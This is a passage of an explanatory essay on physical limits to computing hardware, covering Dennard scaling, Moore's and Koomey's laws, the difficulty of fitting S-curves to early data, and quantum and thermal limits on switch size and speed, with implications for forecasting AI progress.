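# Physical limits on computing and whether hardware progress will follow an S-curve

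## Measures of hardware progress and the argument from physical limits

Computer hardware has improved roughly exponentially since the first electronic machines of the 1940s, as engineers have made components smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Physics limits how far some of these improvements can go. A switch needs at least a few atoms, no signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information always releases a little heat. An exponential trend cannot continue past a fixed limit, so many people expect hardware progress to follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then flattens. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "hardware progress" means, since the phrase covers at least five different quantities.

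### Transistors, clock cycles and power

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors and the wires between them. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others. In CMOS, the technology used in nearly all chips today, the charge on a small capacitor represents a bit (a 0 or a 1). Designers connect a few transistors to make a circuit that computes something like "1 only if both inputs are 1", and connect thousands of these circuits to make one that multiplies two numbers.

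Signals take time to pass through a chain of switches, so a chip uses a clock signal to keep its circuits in step. The signal rises and falls at a fixed rate, and in each clock cycle (one rise and fall) the circuits store what they have computed and begin the next step. A chip running at 3 gigahertz goes through three billion cycles per second. Each cycle has to last long enough for the slowest chain of switches to settle, so faster transistors permit a faster clock. The number of operations completed per cycle varies widely. Early processors often took several cycles to do one addition, while a modern AI chip finishes many thousands of multiplications in every cycle.

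A chip's power draw is the electrical energy it takes in per second, in watts, and practically all of it leaves again as heat. Much of it goes into charging and emptying those small capacitors. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, give the standard formula for this active power:

P = C V² f

Here C is the capacitance that the chip switches, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The formula squares the voltage, so lowering V saves more power than lowering C or f by the same proportion. Transistors also waste some power by leaking a little current even when they are off. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI and its hardware, puts the power draw of one AI chip at full load at around 1,000 watts, about that of a microwave oven.

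For some three decades, until about 2005, a method known as Dennard scaling improved the size, speed and energy use of transistors together. Robert Dennard of IBM set it out in the early 1970s, and Borkar and Chien go through the arithmetic. Shrinking every dimension of a transistor by 30 per cent halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. The switching delay also falls by 30 per cent, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Capacitance falls by the same share, and if the voltage is cut by 30 per cent too, each switching event takes 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of the energy it took before. Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the clock rate therefore draw 2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 0.96 of the old power, which is almost no change. While Dennard scaling lasted, the choice of measure for hardware progress mattered little because all the measures rose together, but they have since diverged.

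### Five measures

Most people associate Moore's law with transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, but Gordon Moore originally described the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he observed that this number had doubled roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he lowered the expected pace to a doubling about every two years, which is the usual form of the law today.

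Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but past some point defects spoil too many chips, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Density was only one contributor to the growth in the number of components. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverer circuits could add at most another factor of four, so he forecast slower growth.

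People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether Moore's law has ended. Sarah Constantin points out in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) that the number of transistors per chip kept rising after 2011 while the cost per transistor stopped falling. The trend therefore continued under the popular version of the law, which counts transistors, but stalled under the 1965 criterion, which depends on cost.

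Clock speed is the number of cycles per second. It is most directly related to latency, the delay before one result arrives, especially in calculations where each step needs the result of the previous one. It is a much weaker measure of throughput, the number of results per second, because designers can also raise throughput by running more circuits in parallel.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule of energy. For AI the usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as a multiplication, and FLOP per joule is the same quantity as FLOP/s per watt. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, a trend known as Koomey's law. The researchers combined each machine's performance at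 full load, taken mostly from a historical data set by the economist William Nordhaus, with measurements of the power it drew at that load. The law therefore doesn't describe idle computers, and most desktop machines are idle most of the time. Efficiency grew more slowly after 2000, with a doubling time of 2.6 years according to Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*.

Moore's law and Koomey's law describe what an industry achieved over a certain period and are not laws of physics. Moore's law also became a target. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), a history published by the Computer History Museum, describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives, and Koomey and colleagues note that engineers calibrated their rate of innovation against it. A trend like this can end for purely economic reasons, because nobody wants to pay for the next step, whereas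 a physical limit such as the speed of light holds regardless of spending.

Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

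Price-performance can change without any change in engineering, because prices include the seller's profit. It also moves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then close to doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Growth would therefore have appeared to level off in the summer of 2024, shortly before it sped up.

The last measure is total installed computing power, which is what the world's chips could do if they all ran at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database expresses it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting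 servers and buildings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the combined computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Performance per chip has grown only about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Much of the difference comes from factories making more chips, so installed computing power could keep rising for some time after chips stopped improving.

The growth rate of a single stock of chips can depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) rose 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

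### The argument in five premises

The argument from physical limits to slower AI progress circulates in several versions. Constantin begins with the smallest workable transistor and arrives at slower growth of AI models, and the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers draws a stronger conclusion from atoms, heat and the speed of light. A forum post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, starts from the energy cost of a computation. The versions share a structure, which comes to five premises:

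1. Each measure of hardware progress has a physical ceiling.
2. The ceiling is near enough to matter for forecasts.
3. No change of technology avoids it.
4. Growth slows gradually as the ceiling nears, instead of running on and stopping suddenly.
5. The measure that flattens is one on which AI progress depends.

If all five hold, AI progress will lose one of its main supports, gradually, and within the period that forecasters care about.

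A ceiling here means the highest value a measure can reach under a stated physical limit and technology. The obvious limit on density is the size of atoms. Clock speed is limited by the time a switch takes to change state and the time a signal takes to travel. Energy efficiency is limited by the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing one bit, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. No constant of nature directly limits price-performance or installed computing power, so an advocate of the argument has to derive ceilings for these measures from the ceilings on the other measures, or from the supply of things like energy and materials.

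The time left before a measure reaches its ceiling depends on its pace of growth and its headroom, the factor by which it can still grow. If a measure doubles every d years and has headroom H, it reaches the ceiling after d × log₂ H years, provided the pace holds. Koomey and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Feynman that the computers of 1985 could in theory become 10¹¹ times as efficient while still using electrons for switching. They calculate that efficiency had improved by a factor of 4 × 10⁴ by 2009. That leaves a headroom of 2.5 million, or about 21 doublings, which would take about 33 years from 2009 at the historical rate and 55 years at Koomey's slower rate for the period after 2000. Exponential growth at these rates would use up even a millionfold headroom in roughly a working lifetime.

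The argument includes a premise about technology because a limit on one kind of machine may not apply to its successor. Koomey and colleagues found that around 1960, when transistors were replacing vacuum tubes, the most and least electricity-intensive computers on the market differed by a factor of about a hundred. Some limits apply only to silicon transistors and others to any machine, and the argument works only if the limit would still hold after another technology replaced silicon transistors. The Landauer limit is a difficult case because it applies only to logic that discards information. Reversible logic keeps enough information to run backwards and has no such minimum energy use. The forum post lists the impracticality of reversible computing as an explicit assumption.

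The existence of a physical limit does not imply that growth will slow gradually as hardware approaches it. Growth could in principle continue at full speed until the last doubling and then stop, and forecasters would see no warning in the past trend. If growth instead slows well in advance, forecasters should see the slowdown in the data and should expect growth below the past trend even while hardware is still far from the limit.

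The link to AI is easiest to see in a formula. Constantin writes the computation that goes into training an AI model as a product:

compute = training time × number of cores × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

A core is one of the processing units that work in parallel, and utilisation is the share of time they spend on useful calculation. A ceiling on the speed of each core stops one of the four factors from growing. Whether their product also stops growing depends on the other three, and on how many more cores a developer can afford to buy and power. Clock speed enters the formula only as one component of peak FLOP/s.

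Clock speed has already flattened. It rose from under a megahertz in the first microprocessor of 1971 to a few gigahertz, and has stayed there since about 2004 because chips could not shed the heat that faster clocks would produce. Throughput kept growing as chips gained cores. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* describes a typical generation of chips after the change. The number of transistors doubles, and the extra transistors are used to double the number of cores. Each switching event takes half the energy, and the clock speed is held steady so that power stays the same. Peak throughput doubles, provided that the software can keep every core busy.

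Graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use, took this furthest. Their performance per chip has grown 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold over ten years, while clock speed stayed on its plateau. A forecaster in 2005 who equated hardware progress with clock speed would have correctly predicted the S-curve but badly underestimated how much computing a chip would do in 2025. The same forecast would have been much more accurate for a program whose steps must run strictly one after another.

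## Exponential growth and S-curves

People who expect hardware progress to level off often start from the observation that nothing grows exponentially forever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gives the usual example of bacteria, which keep doubling until they reach the edge of the dish, and applies the point to Moore's law and to AI. The observation is true, but it doesn't show when growth will level off. One commenter agreed that AI progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. To turn a ceiling into a forecast, forecasters also have to assume a shape for the curve below it, and they usually choose the logistic curve.

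### The logistic curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838 to describe populations that run short of resources. Its equation is

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

Here y is the value of the measure at time t, and K is the ceiling. The constant r is the growth rate at the very beginning, when y is tiny (a doubling time of two years corresponds to an r of about 0.35 per year). The midpoint t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of K. At any moment the measure grows, as a proportion of its current level, at the rate

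r(1 − y/K)

The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. While y is small, this term is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling, the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its original value, and it continues to fall towards zero as y approaches the ceiling.

Long before the midpoint, the logistic is nearly identical to the exponential curve K e^(r(t−t₀)). The ratio of the logistic to the exponential is exactly 1 − y/K, so the logistic is 1 per cent below the exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 10 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent. If a measure initially doubles every two years, it takes about seven years to grow from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling, and about 13 more to reach 90 per cent.

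The matching exponential reaches K at the midpoint, when the logistic curve has reached only K/2. If growth is logistic, the simple formula for the time left before a ceiling, d × log₂ H, therefore gives roughly the time left until the midpoint. Koomey and colleagues' calculation from Feynman's estimate left about 21 doublings of energy efficiency. On a logistic curve, about the first 18 of these would look exponential to anyone who could not detect a shortfall of less than 10 per cent.

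### Estimating a ceiling from data

Hardware data scatter around their trend because companies release products at irregular intervals and the products vary in quality. If the scatter is about 10 per cent, the bend in a logistic curve is smaller than the scatter until the measure is within three or four doublings of its ceiling, K. A forecaster with many data points can average away some of the scatter, but must also estimate the growth rate, r, and a slightly lower r looks much like a slight bend. In practice, nobody can estimate K from noisy data until the measure is within a few doublings of it.

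Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why more careful fitting doesn't solve this. Early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling, and past the midpoint the reverse is true. In one simulation they took five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 per cent of the ceiling, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look better than it is, because a single estimate is far more uncertain and the researchers had assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar result: when the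 simulated data stopped partway up the curve, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

The standard figures on this uncertainty come from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), which reports about 35,000 fits on simulated data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 per cent of the true value at 90 per cent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives nearly the same rule with 95 per cent confidence. Estimates improve quickly as the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to cumulative American crude oil output from traditional wells, where the data cover 85 per cent of the curve, and puts the uncertainty on the ceiling at 2.8 per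 cent.

The rule is less helpful for hardware than it sounds. Data covering the first half of an S-curve end only one doubling below the ceiling, when the percentage growth rate has already halved. Debecker and Modis's figures also assume that the process is logistic, which a forecaster usually can't know in advance. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, some people don't trust any estimate made before the midpoint.

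Logistic curves fitted to early data also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who by 2007 had spent 22 years fitting such curves, warns that every fitting program has this tendency. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, which puts the midpoint at about the date of the forecast. They give the example of world oil production, which the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have been announcing an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising.

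A logistic curve fitted to AI progress may have the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found a midpoint on 6 June 2025. The newest model in their data dated from November 2025, so the midpoint fell just before the data ended, which is where Sandberg and colleagues would expect an unreliable fit to place it. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

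Sandberg and colleagues' main suggestion is to use knowledge about the process from outside the data, including the ceiling, K, if possible. This is a good reason to work out the ceilings on hardware from physics. A forecaster who can calculate K that way doesn't have to guess it from a bend in the curve that may be too small to see.

### Slowing far below the ceiling

Claims about past slowdowns can also be checked against a known ceiling. One estimate gives silicon chips roughly 200-fold headroom in energy efficiency, which puts them at about 0.5 per cent of their ceiling. On a logistic curve, their growth rate would have fallen by only about 0.5 per cent so far, lengthening a two-year doubling time by about four days.

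The doubling time in Koomey's law rose from 1.57 years to 2.6 years, which means the growth rate fell by about 40 per cent. If a logistic approach to the ceiling caused this slowdown, efficiency would already be at about 40 per cent of its ceiling. If the ceiling is instead roughly 200 times higher than current efficiency, the slowdown needs another explanation, such as the end of Dennard scaling. The ceiling could still be the cause only if efficiency follows a different curve, one that slows earlier than a logistic.

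There is a reasonable case for using a curve other than the logistic. The logistic fits the growth of bacteria that share a fixed supply of food, because each new bacterium leaves a little less for the others. Modis thinks a forecaster should normally be able to name something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource before fitting a logistic. Chips have no obvious equivalent. A chip with a tenth of the greatest possible transistor density hasn't used up 10 per cent of a resource, and no law of physics makes the next improvement 10 per cent slower.

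A measure could instead grow exponentially until it hits the ceiling and then stop. Sandberg and colleagues describe a less abrupt version in which growth is exponential up to half the ceiling and then begins to slow. Even noise-free data from the exponential stretch would be consistent with any ceiling at least twice as high as the last data point.

At the other extreme, each doubling could be harder than the one before because engineers use up the easy improvements first. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve that Sandberg and colleagues list, behaves like this. Its equation is y = K e^(−b e^(−ct)), where b and c are constants, and its growth rate is c ln(K/y). This rate is proportional to the number of doublings left, so it falls steadily from the beginning. Moore reasoned similarly in 1975 when he predicted slower growth because clever circuit design could contribute little more.

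The table compares the three shapes for a measure that starts at one millionth of its ceiling. The last three columns give the growth rate as a percentage of the initial growth rate.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doublings left | Sudden stop | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 100 | 99.9 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 38 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 99 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 100 | 90 | 17 |
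| 50% | 1.0 | 100 | 50 | 5 |

At 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, growth may have barely slowed or may have slowed by more than 60 per cent, depending on the shape of the curve. We therefore can't infer much from a slowdown about how close the ceiling is unless we have an independent reason to prefer one shape. The shape can also reverse the usual bias in estimates of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an estimate made before the midpoint usually as a lower bound, but as an upper bound if growth starts to slow early.

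Long records of steady growth are some evidence against the Gompertz curve, which never has an exponential phase. On that curve, a measure that had grown a trillionfold and could grow another 200-fold would now be growing at about a sixth of its original rate. But growth could still be steady for decades and then start to slow along a Gompertz curve when engineers run out of easy improvements.

### A series of S-curves

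A long exponential trend may also consist of several S-curves, each belonging to a different technology. When one technology matures, another takes over and begins a new curve with a higher ceiling. Over a long enough period, the combined curves look like a smooth exponential. A forecaster who fits a single logistic curve to the latest technology will mistake its limit for a limit on overall progress.

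Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such steps in the history of the transistor. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest chip from Fairchild Semiconductor or Intel and divided its transistor count by its area. They used density rather than transistor count because chips had also been getting bigger, doubling in area every 8.3 years.

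Burg and Ausubel then fitted three models to the logarithm of density and compared them using a statistical score that is lower, and therefore better, for models that fit closely with few parameters. A model with two exponential phases, which had doubling times of 17 and 33 months, scored −26. The sum of two logistic curves, with midpoints around 1979 and 2008, scored −40, and the sum of six scored −46. In the six-wave model, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively connect the waves with particular inventions, including the silicon-gate transistor around 1971 and, in the 1990s, the use of deep-ultraviolet light to print circuits. They also suggest that the flat years occur because companies are earning back what they spent on the last advance.

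The waves and the exponential imply about the same long-run pace. The average wave lasted nine years, and a tenfold gain in that time is a doubling about every 33 months, the same as in the later exponential phase. The two models differ on the timing of gains within each decade, which would matter much less for a thirty-year forecast than for planning a product.

The evidence for six separate waves is also weaker than the scores suggest. Each logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so the model uses 18 to fit at most 55 yearly values, and enough logistic curves can closely match almost any rising series. Modis recalls making a similar point to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, who answered half-jokingly, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." The procedure that supplied Burg and Ausubel's starting values searched for steep rises followed by nearly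 flat stretches and favoured the flat ones, which biases the result towards plateaus.

Burg and Ausubel acknowledge the danger of overfitting (matching accidents in the data instead of the trend). They reply that six waves cut the unexplained variance by an order of magnitude, and that they took the timing of the waves directly from the data. The penalty for extra parameters does guard against overfitting, but taking the timing from the data does little, since they judged the model on those same data. Chips released after 2013 would have made a better test, but Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014. Burg and Ausubel think unofficial estimates for later chips support the model, though they could not confirm those estimates.

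The data also come almost entirely from Intel. As eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* points out, Intel's progress stalled in recent years while the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung continued to advance. A flat stretch in the data may therefore reflect Intel's difficulties more than the state of the technology.

Burg and Ausubel made their projection by reducing each wave to its midpoint and fitting another logistic curve through the six midpoints. This "hyperlogistic" levels off after one or possibly two more waves. They call it a speculative leap, and it is one, because it estimates a ceiling from six points that themselves come from an uncertain fit. They also cite calculations that put the fundamental limits of physics many orders of magnitude beyond present manufacturing, so if density does level off that soon, the cause will be a nearer obstacle. They suggest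 heat and cost as candidates.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the idea of successive curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year after that. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing power to keep growing exponentially through some other technology.

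Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, describes how one technology replaces another. Each technology follows an S-curve, and as it matures, investors put more money into possible successors. By the time the old technology nears its limit, the next one is usually working in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

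Kurzweil's five technologies provide only four transitions, a small sample, and he chose them knowing how each had ended. A theorem by Ge and colleagues shows how much continued growth depends on new technologies. It concerns the product of several logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate drops a step each time a curve flattens, and it levels off after the last midpoint. With ten curves, growth would fall to about half its original rate once five had flattened. The rate stays constant only if a new technology appears whenever an old one stops improving, and brings as large a gain. Ge and colleagues were writing about AI breakthroughs when they cautioned that "there is no guarantee" of more, but the same caution applies to hardware.

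Kurzweil's forecast has had mixed results so far. Price-performance kept growing after 2019, but Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year for AI chips means a doubling about every 21 months, much slower than his doubling every year. In 2004 he named three-dimensional molecular computing as the next technology, but more than twenty years later nearly all chips still use silicon CMOS.

His argument also applies only to limits of a particular technology, such as the need to maintain a vacuum inside a tube. Any successor to silicon would still face limits like the speed of light, so how much improvement another S-curve could bring depends on how far silicon still is from those limits.

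## How small and how fast a switch can be

The limits on speed and memory that apply to any machine, whatever its materials, are too far from present hardware to matter for forecasts. The limits are nearer for a switch in which an electron crosses an energy barrier. Real transistors have almost stopped shrinking, though they are still well short of even these nearer limits.

### Limits on any machine

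A computer works by changing from one state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how fast any system can reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the change takes a time of at least

t = h/4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A system can therefore flip back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times per second. If it must pass through a long series of different states, as a computer normally does, the maximum is half that. Each extra joule of E thus adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

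Physicists already had a similar limit, but it depended on the spread of the system's energy rather than the average. It therefore allowed a system with low average energy to change quickly if the spread was wide enough, which the new theorem rules out. Quantum mechanics treats a state as a mixture of components with definite energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state has fully changed when these oscillations cancel out in a comparison with the starting state. If the average energy is low, fast components can make up only a small share of the mixture, too small to cancel the slow ones. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, later proved that a system can reach the limit set by the two results together exactly only when the spread equals the average.

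In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the kilogram an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among parallel processors doesn't change the total, because each processor has less energy and runs proportionally slower. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a limit of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics thought Bremermann's limit rested on a misreading of the uncertainty principle.

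Energy and size also limit memory. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, gives the most information that a sphere of radius R and energy E can contain:

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole attains the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimates that a litre-sized laptop could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all its matter turned into radiation.

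A laptop like that would be a plasma at roughly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To remove its errors fast enough, it would need a power throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also gives a figure for ordinary matter, in which each of about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stores a bit and changes it 10¹⁵ times per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

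Even the lower figure is too remote to affect a forecast for this century, because a logistic curve approaching either ceiling would look almost exactly like an exponential until well after 2100. Suppose a one-kilogram machine performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, about the rate of a leading AI chip using 4-bit numbers. If its speed grew 1.6-fold a year, the pace of AI chips since 2015, it would reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter in about 118 years and the higher one in about 170. Each floating-point operation consists of perhaps thousands of elementary ones, but counting those would shorten these times by less than 20 years.

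Lloyd explains the gap by noting that nearly all of a real computer's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and that it uses many particles to store each bit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) estimates that millions of electrons move in each logic gate. This seems high for the newest transistors, since a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad charged to 0.7 volts holds only about 440 electrons, though the attached wires hold more. Some of this redundancy is useful, because a bit made of many electrons is harder to disturb.

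The argument that energy limits speed also has a gap. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, accepts that energy limits how many distinct states a system can pass through, but denies that every operation needs a new one. His counterexample is a quantum computer with a built-in clock that counts completed operations. The clock starts in a superposition of many readings, spread over a range about as wide as the program is long. This superposition moves along the clock as a wave, and the computer carries out each operation as the wave passes it. Because the wave is so broad, each step barely changes it, and the whole program takes the machine through only about three distinct states, however many operations it contains.

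The whole program then takes a time of the same order as the minimum time to flip a single bit. Idle steps before and after the program keep the broad wave from mixing finished and unfinished work. In Jordan's example, the idle stretch at each end is twice as long as the program, and a measurement finds the completed answer at least 88 per cent of the time. As programs get longer, the machine in this version runs more slowly, but its energy falls faster than its speed, so the number of operations per second per unit of energy grows without limit.

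A fast computer of this kind is unlikely to be built soon, but the construction shows that energy alone does not limit a computer's speed to Lloyd's number. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point in its account of Lloyd's work. Jordan concludes that a limit on speed also needs assumptions about how fast signals travel and how densely a machine can pack information. In conventional chips, that density depends on the size of a switch.

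### A switch with one electron

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, worked out how small and fast a switch could be if it represented a bit by the position of a single electron. The electron sits in one of two wells separated by an energy barrier, the left for 0 and the right for 1. Switching the bit requires lowering the barrier or giving the electron enough energy to cross it. In this model, a transistor's source and drain are the wells, and the channel between them is the barrier, which the gate raises and lowers.

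Heat can accidentally push the electron over a barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At a probability of one half, the electron's position no longer carries any information. The barrier must therefore be at least kT ln 2, which is equal to the Landauer limit.

The uncertainty principle then supplies a size and a time. It says that nobody can fix a particle's position and momentum precisely at once, and a similar relation links energy and time. An electron of mass m and energy E has momentum √(2mE), so Zhirnov and colleagues estimate the smallest width and the shortest switching time as

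x = ħ/√(2mE) and t = ħ/E

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, a barrier of kT ln 2 gives a width of 1.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and a time of 0.037 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Packed edge to edge, about 4.7 × 10¹³ such switches would fit on a square centimetre. If all of them switched as fast as they could, the power per unit of area would be

energy per switch × switches per area ÷ switching time = 2mE³/ħ³

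or 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre. That is about 600 times the power that leaves the same area of the Sun's surface, and no cooling system could remove it.

These numbers are good to within a factor of about two. The textbook form of the uncertainty principle has ħ/2 in place of ħ, which would halve the minimum width. The switching time is a little too short, because Margolus and Levitin's theorem requires h/4E, which is 0.058 picoseconds for the same energy. Zhirnov and colleagues quote a higher power density, 5 to 10 megawatts. Power rises with the cube of E, so a barrier only 10 to 40 per cent above kT ln 2 would account for the difference, and they argue that the barrier has to be higher than that minimum.

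Their reason is tunnelling. A quantum particle behaves partly like a wave, and the wave fades gradually inside a barrier instead of stopping at its edge. If the barrier is thin enough, some of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron may turn up there without ever having had the energy to climb over. For a rectangular barrier of width a, the probability is about

P = e^(−2a√(2mE)/ħ)

At the minimum width the exponent is −2, so the probability of tunnelling is about 14 per cent. Combined with the 50 per cent chance of a thermal jump, this means the electron ends up on the wrong side more than half the time. Zhirnov and colleagues calculate that thermal jumps set the minimum energy for barriers wider than about 5 nm, and that tunnelling can raise it considerably for thinner ones.

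A practical switch needs a much higher barrier in any case, because a transistor that conducts half the time when it is off is useless. *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, a set of lecture slides, assumes that an off transistor leaks about a hundred-thousandth of the maximum current. That takes a barrier of about 11 kT, or 16 times kT ln 2. Leakage grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 0.06 electronvolts (the energy an electron gains from 0.06 volts) increases leakage tenfold. This is why engineers could not keep cutting the supply voltage as transistors shrank, which helped end Dennard scaling.

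Electrons tunnel more easily in silicon because they can move there as if they had only about a fifth of their normal mass. With that mass and a barrier of 11 kT, the formula above gives as much tunnelling as thermal leakage when the barrier is about 4.5 nm wide. Each nanometre removed from that width multiplies the tunnelling by more than ten.

The 1.5 nm figure sometimes quoted as the smallest possible switch is the size of a switch that uses the lowest possible energy. A higher barrier can confine an electron more tightly. By the same formula, a barrier of one electronvolt permits a width of 0.2 nm, about the size of an atom. *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (Lent, Liu and Timler, 2004) gives the example of quantum-dot cellular automata, in which the arrangement of charge within a tiny cell represents a bit. It describes work on molecular versions that are notably smaller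 than 1.5 nm and could run at room temperature, although the prototypes of the time worked only at very low temperatures.

Extra-small switches still have the power problem. Switches with a one-electronvolt barrier, run at full density and speed, would release over 100,000 times as much heat as the least-energy ones. Designers would have to space them out or run them more slowly. Zhirnov and colleagues expected this trade-off to replace the old pattern of density and speed improving together. Clock speeds levelled off at about the time they were writing, while density continued to rise.

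Today's chips run well below the model's speed limit. A clock cycle at 3 gigahertz lasts 333 picoseconds, about 9,000 times the model's minimum switching time. In each cycle, a signal has to pass through a chain of perhaps 20 switches and the wires between them, so a single switch takes a few hundred times as long as the minimum.

### The lengths behind the node names

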